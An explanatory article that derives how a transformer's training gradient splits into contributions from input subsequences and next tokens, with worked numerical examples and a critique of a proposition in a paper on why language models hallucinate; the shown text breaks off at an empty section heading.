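# Decomposing a Transformer's Training Gradient into Contributions from Input Subsequences

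## What are a training gradient and a subsequence?

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, and a large model has billions of them. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a large body of text. The training gradient guides this adjustment by giving, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly.

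A gradient of this kind is hard to interpret directly because it is averaged over many pieces of text, and nothing in the list of numbers links any one number to a particular phrase. Decomposing the gradient by subsequence means splitting it into terms that each belong to a pattern of tokens in the text and a token that might follow. The split is meant to show which patterns in the training text move the parameters, and in which direction.

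In *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, Sun, Gai and colleagues stated the decomposition for transformers, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. They posted the paper in April 2025 and published it later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They wanted to explain hallucinations, which are outputs that depart from the facts or from the text the user supplied. In the conference abstract, they attribute hallucinations to frequent but non-factual associations that outweigh faithful ones. The decomposition of the gradient is a supporting proposition in that argument.

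### From a document to a prediction error

If each word is one token, the sentence "She never drinks coffee at night" has six tokens and yields five prediction tasks: "never" from "She", "drinks" from "She never", and so on, up to "night" from "She never drinks coffee at". A document of *t* tokens yields *t* − 1 tasks, because the first token has nothing before it. The context is the full input from which the model predicts the next token. During training, the context always comes from the document, even where the model would have guessed a different word earlier. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) call this practice teacher forcing in *Large Language Models*, a draft chapter of their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*.

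For a context $s$, the model computes a score $f(s,y)$, the logit, for every token $y$ in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\hat p(y\mid s)=\frac{e^{f(s,y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{f(s,y')}}$$

The textbook chapter gives an example of this with a four-word vocabulary and the context "So long and thanks for". The words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

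The cross-entropy loss for one task is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is about 0.8 if that token is "all" and about 2.5 if it is "that". The next-token loss of a training set is the average cross-entropy loss over all its tasks.

Write $y^*$ for the token that came next, and $\mathbf 1\{y=y^*\}$ for a quantity that equals 1 when $y$ is that token and 0 otherwise. Two lines then give the slope of the loss for each logit:

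$$\ell=-\log\hat p(y^*\mid s)=-f(s,y^*)+\log\sum_{y'}e^{f(s,y')}$$

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f(s,y)}=\hat p(y\mid s)-\mathbf 1\{y=y^*\}$$

The right-hand side of the second line is the prediction error, which is the model's probability for a token, minus 1 if that token came next and minus 0 otherwise. Suppose only three tokens can follow "She never drinks coffee at", the model currently favours "home", and the document continues with "night".

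| Token | Logit | Probability | Came next | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| home | 2 | 0.665 | no | +0.665 |
| night | 1 | 0.245 | yes | −0.755 |
| work | 0 | 0.090 | no | +0.090 |

The errors add up to zero because the probabilities add up to 1 and exactly one token came next. Gradient descent, the basic training method, moves against the slope, so a positive error lowers a logit and a negative error raises it. If training could change the three logits directly, subtracting the full error from each, they would become 1.335, 1.755 and −0.090, and the probability of "night" would rise from 0.245 to 0.551.

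The identity is exact and holds for any model that ends in a softmax and trains on cross-entropy, including models that aren't transformers. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) uses it to prove a lemma about the gradient of a single weight matrix. *A First-Order Mean Field Control Analysis of Transformer Layers under Cross-Entropy Training* (2026) calls the same quantity the softmax residual.

Logits can't move freely in a real model, of course. Training changes the parameters $\theta$, and every parameter affects many logits in many contexts. The chain rule of calculus carries the prediction errors back to the parameters. With $\mathcal L$ for the average loss,

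$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal L=\operatorname*{average}_{(s,\,y^*)}\ \sum_y\big(\hat p(y\mid s)-\mathbf 1\{y=y^*\}\big)\,\nabla_\theta f(s,y)$$

Each task thus adds its prediction errors to the gradient, each multiplied by the derivative of the corresponding logit with respect to the parameters. Plain gradient descent then replaces $\theta$ with $\theta-\eta\nabla_\theta\mathcal L$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and repeats the step with new text.

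Current training differs from this picture in two ways. First, optimisers such as Muon and AdamW transform the gradient before they apply it, so decomposing the gradient does not automatically decompose the change in the parameters. Teoh (2026) used both optimisers to train models of up to 1.2 billion parameters in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*. Second, some developers also train their models to predict tokens beyond the next one. Teoh lists DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among these models. The slope for the extra predictions has the same form, probability minus outcome, but Sun and colleagues' published decomposition covers only the next-token loss.

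### Embeddings and attention

How strongly a logit responds to a parameter depends on the architecture. A transformer first replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of numbers that training also adjusts. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) reports that these vectors may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer in a stack then adds its output to the vector at each position. Feed-forward layers process each position separately. Positions receive information from one another only in the attention layers, each of which consists of several attention heads that run in parallel.

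The usual description of a head involves four matrices, for queries, keys, values and outputs. Elhage and colleagues rewrote it with two, because the four only ever matter through two products. Write $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$. The key-query matrix $W_{KQ}$ sets the weight that position $t$ gives to position $i$, which must not lie after $t$:

$$A_{ti}=\operatorname{softmax}_i\big(x_i^\top W_{KQ}\,x_t\big)$$

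The output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ sets what the head passes on from the positions it weights:

$$\text{output at } t=\sum_{i\le t}A_{ti}\,W_{OV}\,x_i$$

In the coffee sentence, consider the head's work at the position of "at". If the key-query matrix gives "coffee" a score of 2 and each of the other four words a score of 0, the weights are about 0.65 for "coffee" and 0.09 for each of the rest. What reaches the position of "at" is then mostly a transformed copy of the vector for "coffee", which could raise the logit of "night". (The formulas leave out a constant scale factor. Running a model in this combined form would also be very wasteful, as Elhage and colleagues note; the point of the rewriting is analysis.)

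The separation is useful because, with the weights held fixed, the head's output is a linear function of its input vectors. So if the vector at some position is a sum of parts, each part contributes its own identifiable share of the output, and a logit can be written as a sum of such shares. The weights themselves don't separate this way, because the softmax makes each of them depend on every visible token at once.

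### Subsequences

The decomposition uses subsequences, which Sun and colleagues define as what remains of a sequence after deleting zero or more tokens and keeping the rest in order. A subsequence can therefore have gaps. An n-gram, the older unit in language modelling, is a run of *n* adjacent tokens, so every n-gram in a text is also a subsequence of it, but most subsequences are not n-grams.

The context "She never drinks coffee at" contains four two-token n-grams (runs of adjacent tokens), among them (never, drinks) and (coffee, at). It contains ten two-token subsequences, which include those four and six with gaps, such as (never, coffee) and (She, at). The pair (coffee, never) is neither, because its tokens are out of order. Over all lengths, the context has 15 n-grams and 31 non-empty subsequences.

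The gap between the two counts widens fast as sequences get longer. Each position is either in a selection or out of it, so *n* positions allow 2ⁿ selections, one of which is empty. With 20 positions, there are 1,048,575 non-empty selections but only 210 adjacent runs. The larger figure counts selections of positions rather than distinct subsequences, since two selections can produce the same subsequence when a token repeats. For example, (the, dog) arises twice in "the cat saw the dog". The training sequences in Teoh's experiments had 2,048 tokens, which allow a number of selections 617 digits long, so no model could have a separate parameter for each.

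Subsequences are an unwieldy unit, but Sun and colleagues argue that full contexts can't be what a model learns from individually. Most long contexts occur only once in a training set, and a model can't store them all. Their example is Olmo-7B, an openly documented model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on roughly 3 trillion tokens, or more than 400 per parameter. The model has to reuse what it learns from one context in others, and contexts that differ as wholes often have subsequences in common. This seems right, but the ratio only implies that contexts must share parameters. That sharing could equally be based on topic or grammatical role.

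Very small models provide more direct evidence that transformers learn patterns with gaps. Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the two attention matrices of transformers with a single attention layer and no feed-forward layers. They could read the result as a table of what they call skip-trigrams. Each consists of an earlier token, the current token, and a next token whose probability the first two change. In one of their examples, "keep … in mind", the subsequence (keep, in) raises the logit of the next token "mind".

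The same models show that such associations need not be independent. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. This is because one matrix determines how much "in" or "at" attends to "keep", another determines which next tokens "keep" makes more likely, and neither handles all three tokens together. Two pairs of subsequence and next token can therefore be separate terms in a decomposition and still depend on the same parameters.

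### Near-orthogonal vectors

A sum of subsequences is useful inside a model only if later layers can distinguish its terms. Sun and colleagues assign a vector, the subsequence embedding, to each subsequence in a chosen set, and require these vectors to be near-orthogonal. Two unit vectors are orthogonal when their inner product is zero, and a collection of unit vectors is near-orthogonal when the inner products between different members are all close to zero.

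Suppose *u* = (1, 0) stands for the subsequence (never, coffee) and *v* = (0.1, 0.995) for (coffee, at). If a position holds the sum *u* + *v*, its inner product with *u* is 1.1. If it holds only *v*, the inner product is 0.1. Both results are 0.1 above the ideal values of 1 and 0, but a later layer can easily distinguish them with a threshold.

A space of *d* dimensions holds at most *d* exactly orthogonal directions, but if we allow a fixed amount of this error, the number of nearly orthogonal directions can grow exponentially with *d*. The LessWrong post *how much superposition is there* considers a synthetic model with 16,000 directions in 768 dimensions and argues that choosing directions at random is already close to the best possible. Two random directions in that space typically have an inner product of about 0.036 in absolute value.

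The errors accumulate when many vectors are present at once. If a position holds a hundred other random directions at equal strength, the typical disturbance to a single reading is about ten times larger, or 0.36. Near-orthogonality therefore allows a large dictionary of subsequences, as long as only a modest number are strongly present at any one position.

### Input attribution and training data attribution

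Input attribution and training data attribution are easy to confuse. Suppose a trained model continues "She never drinks coffee at" with "night". Input attribution measures how much each part of the prompt mattered, by changing the prompt while keeping the model fixed. For example, one can replace "coffee" with "water" and see whether "night" becomes less likely. Training data attribution is about which training data mattered for the same prompt. For example, would the model still have answered "night" if the documents about coffee and sleep had been missing from its training set? Retraining a large model for every such question would take far too much compute, so researchers estimate the answer.

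Both fields use gradients, which makes them easy to confuse. Gradient-based input attribution measures how an output changes with the input vectors while the parameters stay fixed, whereas the training gradient measures how the loss changes with the parameters. A high input attribution score for "coffee" describes one prompt. It does not identify a document, and Sun and colleagues object that it may not even carry over to another prompt containing the same word.

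Subsequences are attractive here because one can look for them, for example (coffee, at), in a prompt and also count them in a training corpus. Sun and colleagues do both when they trace hallucinations. Finding the same subsequence in both places does not show that the training text caused the output, since the model might have learned to predict "night" from sentences about tea. A subsequence's contribution to the gradient, however large, also does not identify a particular training document, because thousands of documents may contain that subsequence.

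## How does the gradient become a sum over subsequences?

The derivation starts at the end of the network, where a matrix turns a vector of features into logits. This matrix's gradient has a simple form, and subsequences enter it through the feature vector. The matrix that sets the attention weights is harder to handle. Sun and colleagues use a shortcut to cover both matrices in their proof, but half of what they prove is vacuous.

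### The gradient of a linear map

Let $h(s)$ be the vector of features that the model computes from a context $s$. Let $u_y$ be the output embedding of token $y$, a vector that stands for $y$ at the output. A matrix $W$ connects the two:

$$f(s,y)=u_y^\top W\,h(s)$$

The entry of $W$ in row $i$ and column $j$ multiplies the $i$-th number in $u_y$ and the $j$-th number in $h(s)$. The derivative of the logit with respect to that entry is therefore the product of those two numbers. All these products together form a matrix, the outer product $u_y h(s)^\top$. With $e(s,y)$ for the prediction error, the chain rule gives

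$$\nabla_W\mathcal L=\operatorname*{average}_{(s,\,y^*)}\ \sum_y e(s,y)\;u_y\,h(s)^\top$$

Take the context "She never drinks coffee at" again, with errors of +0.665 for "home", −0.755 for "night" and +0.090 for "work". Suppose the feature vector is (1, 0.5) and the three output embeddings are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The gradient for this one task is then

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.665&0.333\\-0.755&-0.378\\0.090&0.045\end{pmatrix}$$

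with one row per token. A gradient step of size 0.1 adds (0.0755, 0.0378) to the row for "night", which raises its logit in this context by about 0.094. It also raises that logit in any other context whose feature vector points in a similar direction, which is how learning from one context reaches another.

*Birth of a Transformer* states the formula as a lemma for the case where the input is a single token with a fixed embedding. In this case, gradient descent only adds multiples of outer products to the starting matrix $W_0$, each pairing an output embedding with an input embedding. (Weight decay, if used, also shrinks $W_0$.) The resulting matrix is an associative memory, since multiplying it by an input token's embedding returns a mixture of the output embeddings that training has linked to that token. *VisionHOPE* (2026) interprets a gradient step on a linear memory the same way, with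 the input as the "write address" and the negative error providing the "write signal".

A second lemma in *Birth of a Transformer* allows any feature vector and collects the terms by next token. In the notation used here, it becomes

$$\nabla_W\mathcal L=\sum_y u_y\Big(\operatorname{average}\big[\hat p(y\mid s)\,h(s)\big]-\operatorname{average}\big[\mathbf 1\{y=y^*\}\,h(s)\big]\Big)^\top$$

The first average collects the features of contexts in which the model gives $y$ a high probability, and the second those of contexts that $y$ actually followed. A feature equally present in both cancels out. This already decomposes the gradient by next token, and the remaining step is to split the feature vectors.

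### Substituting the subsequences

Assume that every feature vector is a weighted sum of subsequence embeddings. Write $q$ for a subsequence from the chosen set $\mathcal S$, $\varphi(q)$ for its embedding, and $a_q(s)$ for its weight in context $s$, which is zero if $s$ does not contain $q$:

$$h(s)=\sum_{q\in\mathcal S}a_q(s)\,\varphi(q)$$

Sun and colleagues prove that transformers can build such features. The pair (coffee, at) needs its own vector here. If its vector were the sum of the vectors for "coffee" and "at", the linear map $W$ would send it to the sum of its outputs for the two words, so the pair could never favour a next token that neither word favours by itself. *Birth of a Transformer* makes this point about sets of embeddings in general, and concludes that such mappings need a non-linear step, for example in a feed-forward layer.

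Substituting the sum into the gradient and changing the order of summation gives

$$\nabla_W\mathcal L=\sum_{q\in\mathcal S}\sum_y c(q,y)\;u_y\,\varphi(q)^\top,\qquad c(q,y)=\operatorname*{average}_{(s,\,y^*)}\big[a_q(s)\,e(s,y)\big]$$

Each pair of a subsequence $q$ and a next token $y$ now has one outer product, with coefficient $c(q,y)$. The pair's contribution to the gradient is the outer product multiplied by this coefficient. The regrouping is exact throughout training because it uses only the assumed form of the features.

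To get from the coefficient to frequencies, suppose that $q$ has the same weight $a_q$ in every context that contains it. The contexts without $q$ add nothing to the average, and so

$$c(q,y)=a_q\cdot P(q)\cdot g(q,y)$$

Here $P(q)$ is the subsequence frequency, the share of contexts that contain $q$. The probability gap $g(q,y)$ is the model's average probability for $y$ over those contexts, minus the share of those contexts in which $y$ actually came next.

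Suppose a training set has ten tasks, and four of their contexts contain (coffee, at):

| Context with (coffee, at) | Probability of "night" | "night" came next | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.3 | yes | −0.7 |
| second | 0.5 | yes | −0.5 |
| third | 0.4 | yes | −0.6 |
| fourth | 0.2 | no | +0.2 |

The frequency is 0.4. The model's average probability for "night" is 0.35, while "night" came next in three of the four cases, or 0.75, so the gap is 0.35 − 0.75 = −0.40. With a weight of 1, the coefficient is 0.4 × (−0.40) = −0.16. Adding the four errors and dividing by ten gives the same number. The same algebra applies when training on a batch of text instead of the full training set, with the frequencies and gaps computed from the batch.

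The formula also reproduces a result that *Birth of a Transformer* derives differently. In that example, the model must identify one of $N$ equally common tokens from the sum of the token's embedding and a random position's embedding. Before training, the model gives every token a probability of $1/N$. Each position is followed by every token equally often, so every gap for a position is zero and positions contribute nothing to the first gradient step. A token's embedding occurs in $1/N$ of the inputs and has a gap of $1/N-1$ for the right answer. With 100 tokens, the coefficient is −0.0099 for the right answer and +0.0001 for each wrong one. After this one highly idealised step, the classifier is almost perfect if the number of dimensions is large.

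The derivation so far has not used near-orthogonality. It matters when recovering a coefficient from the gradient matrix $G$ by computing $u_y^\top G\,\varphi(q)$. If all the embeddings were orthogonal unit vectors, the result would be exactly $c(q,y)$. With near-orthogonal embeddings, every other contribution adds a small error. If $\mathcal S$ has more subsequences than the feature space has dimensions, their embeddings are linearly dependent, so different sets of coefficients can produce the same matrix. The formula still gives each coefficient a definite value from the data, but the gradient matrix alone does not determine those values.

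### The output-value matrix in an attention layer

In a transformer's last attention layer, each position $t$ has its own feature vector $h_t$, and the last position gives it an attention weight $A_t$. If the layer's output goes straight to the logits, then

$$f(s,y)=u_y^\top W_{OV}\sum_t A_t(s)\,h_t(s)$$

This has the form of the linear map above, with the attention-weighted sum of the $h_t$ as the feature vector. The derivation therefore carries over to $W_{OV}$ directly, for ordinary softmax attention as well. Write $\mu_q(s,t)$ for the weight of $q$ in the vector at position $t$, where $q$ must end at $t$ in Sun and colleagues' theorem. The overall weight of $q$ is

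$$a_q(s)=\sum_t A_t(s)\,\mu_q(s,t)$$

Real models store $W_{OV}$ as two factors, $W_{OV}=BC$, and train both. Huang, Liang and Yang (2024), in *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Training Transformers for Next-token Prediction*, merge the factors and note that theoretical work on transformers commonly does so. The decomposition still holds when the factors are kept separate. If $G$ is the gradient for the product, the gradient for $B$ is $GC^\top$ and the gradient for $C$ is $B^\top G$. Each outer product $u_y\varphi(q)^\top$ in $G$ becomes $u_y(C\varphi(q))^\top$ in the gradient for $B$ and $(B^\top u_y)\varphi(q)^\top$ in the gradient for $C$, with the same coefficient.

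Training the two factors of $W_{OV}$ instead of $W_{OV}$ itself changes the path of training. After a small step of size $\eta$ on both factors, their product has moved by about $-\eta(GC^\top C+BB^\top G)$, whereas a direct step on $W_{OV}$ would move it by $-\eta G$. According to an appendix to *Birth of a Transformer*, factors similar to those that one step from a random start would produce still store the same associations if the dimensions are large enough. Other effects build up over many steps. Huang et al. (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, find that gradient descent tends toward combined output-value matrices with a small nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). They use this to explain why transformers so readily associate facts with implications, even where the correlation is spurious. This tendency would not be visible in a single gradient's list of contributions.

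### When a subsequence's weight varies

The product of frequency and gap requires $q$ to have the same weight in every context that contains it. There is little reason to expect this, because both the attention weight $A_t$ and $\mu_q$ depend on everything else in the context.

Sun and colleagues give a formula for $\mu_q$ in a one-layer construction, where its value depends on which other subsequences compete for the same attention. Suppose the chosen set contains (never, at) and (coffee, at), with equally strong attention scores. In "She never drinks coffee at", each gets a weight of about one half. In "He drinks coffee at", the weight of (coffee, at) is close to 1 because it has no competitor.

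If the weight varies, the coefficient acquires a second term. Write $\bar a_q$ for the average weight over the contexts containing $q$, and take the covariance over those same contexts. Then

$$c(q,y)=P(q)\Big[\bar a_q\,g(q,y)+\operatorname{Cov}\big(a_q(s),\,e(s,y)\big)\Big]$$

This is the usual identity for the average of a product. Sun and colleagues omit the covariance from their proof by treating the weight as a constant and taking it outside the average.

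The covariance term can be as large as the first term and cancel it. If (coffee, at) has weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 in the table's four contexts, the average weight is 0.3, and the first term in the brackets is 0.3 × (−0.40) = −0.12. The covariance is +0.12, so the coefficient is zero. The model gives "night" far too little probability after (coffee, at), but the pair contributes nothing to the gradient because the one context where "night" did not follow has most of the weight. If that weight were 1 instead of 0.9, the coefficient would be slightly positive, and the step would lower the logit of "night".

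How often this happens in trained models is an empirical question. The covariance can't exceed the standard deviation of the weight times the standard deviation of the error, so it has little effect where the weight is nearly constant. It should matter most for short subsequences, because they occur in very different contexts.

One could avoid the covariance by redefining the gap as a weighted probability gap, in which each context counts in proportion to $a_q(s)$. With softmax attention and positive $\mu_q$, the coefficient is then exactly $P(q)\,\bar a_q$ times this gap. However, counting in a corpus and averaging the model's probabilities is no longer enough to compute the gap. It also depends on the weights inside the current model, which change during training.

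Grouping by full contexts avoids the covariance, which arises from grouping contexts that share only a part. Huang and colleagues write their loss as a sum over distinct sentences, with each sentence's term multiplied by its frequency in the training set. Identical contexts have identical feature vectors at any given point in training, so nothing varies within a group.

Most transformers also contain normalisation layers, which rescale a vector to a standard length and which the derivation so far leaves out. *Birth of a Transformer* works out, in an appendix, the gradient when such a layer follows the matrix $W$. The formula still contains the prediction error, but divides it by the length of $Wh(s)$ and removes from $u_y$ the part that points along $Wh(s)$. Both operations depend on the context, so the left-hand vector of the outer product now varies from one context to another. The terms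 for one subsequence and one token therefore no longer add up to a multiple of a single outer product.

### The key-query matrix

The key-query matrix affects the logits only through the attention weights, and its gradient is less tidy. The algebra is easiest for linear attention, which drops the softmax and uses the raw attention scores as weights. (These can be negative and need not add up to 1.) With $h_n$ for the vector at the last position,

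$$f(s,y)=\sum_t\big(u_y^\top W_{OV}h_t\big)\big(h_t^\top W_{KQ}h_n\big)$$

The first bracket is the amount that position $t$ would add to the logit of $y$ per unit of attention. Call it $b_t(s,y)$. Differentiating with respect to $W_{KQ}$ gives

$$\nabla_{W_{KQ}}\mathcal L=\operatorname*{average}_{(s,\,y^*)}\ \sum_t\Big[\sum_y e(s,y)\,b_t(s,y)\Big]h_t\,h_n^\top$$

The output embedding $u_y$ no longer appears in the outer product. For the output-value matrix, the next tokens "night" and "home" change the parameters along different directions. Here they share one direction, and their errors combine into a single number inside the square brackets. We can still write a separate term for each next token, but the terms can cancel, and we can't recover them from the matrix alone.

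A second difficulty is that $h_t$ occurs twice, once in the outer product and once inside $b_t$. Replacing each copy with its sum of subsequences yields a term for every pair of subsequences that end at the same position. Suppose the vector at "at" is the sum of the embeddings of (never, at) and (coffee, at). One of the resulting terms changes how much attention (coffee, at) attracts, and its size depends on how strongly $W_{OV}$ links (never, at) to "night". If the weights are constant and each pair ends together at most once per context, the coefficient of such a term is

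$$\big(u_y^\top W_{OV}\,\varphi(r)\big)\;\mu_q\,\mu_r\;P(q,r)\;g(q,r,y)$$

where $P(q,r)$ is the share of contexts in which $q$ and $r$ end at the same position, and $g(q,r,y)$ is the gap over those contexts. So frequency times gap does survive, but for pairs. There can be many of these: "She never drinks coffee at" has 16 subsequences that end in "at", and hence 256 ordered pairs. (Under linear attention, the same mixing is present in the output-value gradient, where it hides in the attention weight inside $a_q$.)

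If the output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ links nothing to any token, $b_t$ is zero everywhere and the key-query matrix gets no gradient. *Birth of a Transformer* reports something similar in experiments on small two-layer transformers, where training the key-query matrices achieved nothing until the second layer's output matrix had learned its associations.

Restoring the softmax changes the formula in one place. Attention weights must now add up to 1, so a position can gain attention only at the expense of others. Inside the sum over positions, $h_t$ in the outer product becomes

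$$A_t\,(h_t-\bar h),\qquad \bar h=\sum_i A_i h_i$$

The lemma for this gradient in *Birth of a Transformer* covers the case where $W_{KQ}$ is zero, so all the weights are equal and $\bar h$ is the plain average. Because $\bar h$ mixes all positions, the sum also includes pairs of subsequences that end at different positions.

A context of a single token shows how much linear attention can differ from softmax attention. Under softmax, that token always gets all the attention, so the model's output depends only on the merged output-value matrix, as Huang and colleagues note. The key-query matrix gets no gradient, because $h_t-\bar h$ is zero. Under linear attention, the weight is the raw score, so the key-query matrix would get a gradient from this context.

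### Sun and colleagues' proposition

Sun and colleagues state the result informally as Proposition 2.5 and formally, in an appendix, as Proposition A.1. The rest of this section follows the April 2025 version. The NeurIPS abstract lists Nouha Dziri as an additional author and places the input-output associations in "fully-connected layers" instead of "linear layers".

The formal set-up makes four simplifications. The last layer uses linear attention. All contexts have the same length $n$. They all end with the same marker token, and the proof gives this token the same feature vector in every context, so $h_n$ is constant. No token occurs more than $\tau$ times in a context.

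Treating $h_n$ as constant is a strong assumption. According to the paper's theorem, $h_n$, the vector at the last position, combines subsequences that end with the marker, such as "coffee" followed by the marker. It is constant only if the chosen set contains no such subsequences, or if they happen to have the same weights in every context.

The proof then groups the parameters into two families of quantities, which are the brackets in the linear-attention formula:

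$$\bar\Psi_t(y,s)=u_y^\top W_{OV}h_t(s),\qquad \bar\omega_t(s)=h_t(s)^\top W_{KQ}h_n$$

The logit is the sum of $\bar\Psi_t\,\bar\omega_t$ over the positions. Sun and colleagues differentiate the loss with respect to each family, add up the derivatives, and expand $h_t$ into subsequences. This gives one scalar term $\Delta(q,y)$ per family for each subsequence and next token, and two bounds:

$$|\Delta^{OV}(q,y)|\le\tau\,\|W_{KQ}\|_2\,P(q)\,|g(q,y)|$$

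$$|\Delta^{KQ}(q,y)|\le\tau\,\|W_{OV}\|_2\,P(q)\,|g(q,y)|$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The proposition combines the two: the absolute values of the two summed derivatives together are at most the sum of these terms over all subsequences and tokens. Sun and colleagues conclude that training has converged if the terms are collectively small. (The formal statement lacks the absolute-value bars around the gap. Read literally, it would require a negative upper bound on an absolute value whenever the model underestimates a token. The informal statement and the proof have the bars.)

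### Problems in the proof

None of the following problems appears in the paper, but each takes only a short calculation to confirm.

The proof differentiates with respect to $\bar\Psi$ and $\bar\omega$, which are not parameters. There is one value of $\bar\Psi$ for every context, position and token, and training can't adjust these values separately because they all depend on the same matrices. The paper argues that it is enough for the derivatives with respect to all of these quantities to become small. If each derivative becomes small individually, this is correct by the chain rule, as long as the features stay bounded. But that condition is much stronger than stationarity, since it amounts to requiring correct probabilities in each context separately, wherever the attention score is not zero. The proof also bounds only the signed sum of the derivatives, in which positive and negative terms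 can cancel, so the individual derivatives need not be small.

For the output-value family, they always cancel. The derivative with respect to $\bar\Psi_t(y,s)$ is proportional to $e(s,y)\,\bar\omega_t(s)$, and $\bar\omega_t(s)$ does not depend on $y$. The sum is therefore

$$\operatorname*{average}_{(s,\,y^*)}\ \sum_t\bar\omega_t(s)\sum_y e(s,y)=0$$

because prediction errors add up to zero over the vocabulary. This holds for any parameters, including those of an untrained model. The bound on this half of the proposition is true, but it is a bound on zero and says nothing about convergence.

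The matrix for "She never drinks coffee at" shows what went wrong. Its entries are far from zero, but each of its columns adds up to zero, and the proof in effect adds up the columns. The gradient of $W_{OV}$ itself keeps the rows apart, because each error comes with its own output embedding. The matrix form therefore supports a statement that does have content. If all the embeddings have length 1, the triangle inequality gives

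$$\|\nabla_{W_{OV}}\mathcal L\|_F\le\sum_{q\in\mathcal S}\sum_y|c(q,y)|$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With constant weights, each term on the right is $|a_q|\,P(q)\,|g(q,y)|$. This is the kind of bound that Sun and colleagues wanted: if every product of frequency and gap is small enough that the total is small, then so is the gradient of the output-value matrix. It needs neither linear attention nor the marker token.

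The key-query half does not vanish, since $\bar\Psi_t(y,s)$ differs between tokens and the errors no longer cancel automatically. It is still one number summed over contexts and positions, so two contexts that would change the matrix in different directions can offset each other. The proof contains only single subsequences because differentiating with respect to $\bar\omega_t$ leaves out the factor $h_t h_n^\top$ that the chain rule would supply for $W_{KQ}$, and with it the second copy of $h_t$. Restoring that factor produces the pairs of subsequences.

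Both halves also use the constant weight, and the bounds can fail if the weight varies. Suppose two contexts contain $q$, with errors of +0.5 and −0.5 for some token, and weights of 1 and 0.5. The gap is zero, so the bounds are zero too, but the weighted errors add up to 0.25.

Repetition causes the same failure even if $\mu_q$ is constant. The subsequence (coffee, at) ends at one position in "She never drinks coffee at" and at two in "He drinks coffee at home and at". The proof first counts the second context twice, then replaces the result with $\tau$ times the ordinary frequency and gap, which count each context once. If the error is −0.5 in the first context and +0.5 in the second, the ordinary gap is zero, but the sum that counts repetitions is +0.5. This replacement is valid if $q$ ends equally often in every context that contains it, but a cap on repetition doesn't guarantee that.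 The corrected formula needs no special treatment of repetition, because the sum over positions in $a_q(s)$ already includes it and the covariance accounts for its variation across contexts.

### The layers before the last

Sun and colleagues list the network's earlier layers among the parameters whose convergence they want to analyse, but they don't derive gradients for them. Part of the derivation does extend. Treat the embedding $\varphi(q)$ itself as a trainable vector, and hold fixed both the attention in the last layer and the weights $\mu_q$. The derivative of the logit with respect to $\varphi(q)$ is then $a_q(s)\,W_{OV}^\top u_y$, and

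$$\nabla_{\varphi(q)}\mathcal L=\sum_y c(q,y)\;W_{OV}^\top u_y$$

The coefficients are the same as before. In the construction Sun and colleagues use for two-token subsequences, $\varphi(q)$ is one column of a feed-forward matrix, so the formula gives only part of that matrix's gradient. The formula leaves out how changing $\varphi(q)$ affects attention in the last layer.

The remaining parameters determine the size of the weights $\mu_q$, and their gradients do not separate by subsequence. A change to an earlier attention matrix that gives (coffee, at) more weight takes some away from (never, at) in every context containing both. The gradient for that matrix depends on which subsequences occur together and on how the later layers use each one, so it cannot be written as a list of separate frequencies and gaps. A trained model also need not have a column or neuron dedicated to any particular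 subsequence.

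## What does each contribution say about the model's predictions?

Sun and colleagues illustrate hallucination with prompts about a singer whose name begins with "El". In one case, the right answer is Elvis Crespo, but OpenAI's model GPT-4o gives a different answer. They attribute the error to a shorter subsequence that is more common in the training data.

A toy version with ten training tasks is small enough to calculate by hand. In eight tasks, the context is "singer El" and the next token is "ton". In the other two, the context is "Latin singer El" and the next token is "vis". These are the only two possible next tokens. The chosen set contains only (singer, El) and (Latin, El), each with weight 1 wherever it occurs, and all embeddings are orthogonal unit vectors.

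Before training, the model gives each token a probability of 0.5. With constant weights of 1, a coefficient is simply the subsequence frequency times the probability gap. For "ton", this gives:

| Subsequence | Frequency | Average probability of "ton" | Share followed by "ton" | Gap | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (singer, El) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| (Latin, El) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.1 |

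The coefficient is also the predicted count of "ton" minus its actual count, divided by the number of tasks. Over the ten contexts with (singer, El), the model's probabilities for "ton" add up to 5, but "ton" came next 8 times, so the coefficient is −3/10, or −0.3. For (Latin, El), the probabilities add up to 1 and "ton" never came next, which gives +0.1.

As with a single prediction error, a negative coefficient raises the token's logit wherever the subsequence occurs, and a positive one lowers it. The coefficients for "vis" are +0.3 and −0.1, since the prediction errors in each context add up to zero.

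A step of size 1 raises the logit of "ton" in the context "singer El" by 0.3. "Latin singer El" contains both subsequences, so its logit for "ton" changes by +0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2, while its logit for "vis" falls by 0.2. The probability of "ton" after "Latin singer El" rises from 0.50 to 0.60, even though "ton" never follows that context in the data. With further steps of the same size, this probability peaks at 0.62 after the second step and drops below 0.50 only after the seventh.

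Sun and colleagues conclude from their proposition that frequent subsequences get stronger learning signals, and that even a large gap for a rare subsequence hardly moves the parameters. The first step fits this description, since (Latin, El) has the larger gap but a coefficient only a third as large. But the weak signal is only part of the problem for the Latin prompt. The common subsequence also occurs in that prompt, and its contribution pushes the prediction the wrong way. (Whether real models learn frequent subsequences first is an empirical question, which this arithmetic can't settle.)

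### How to read the size of a coefficient

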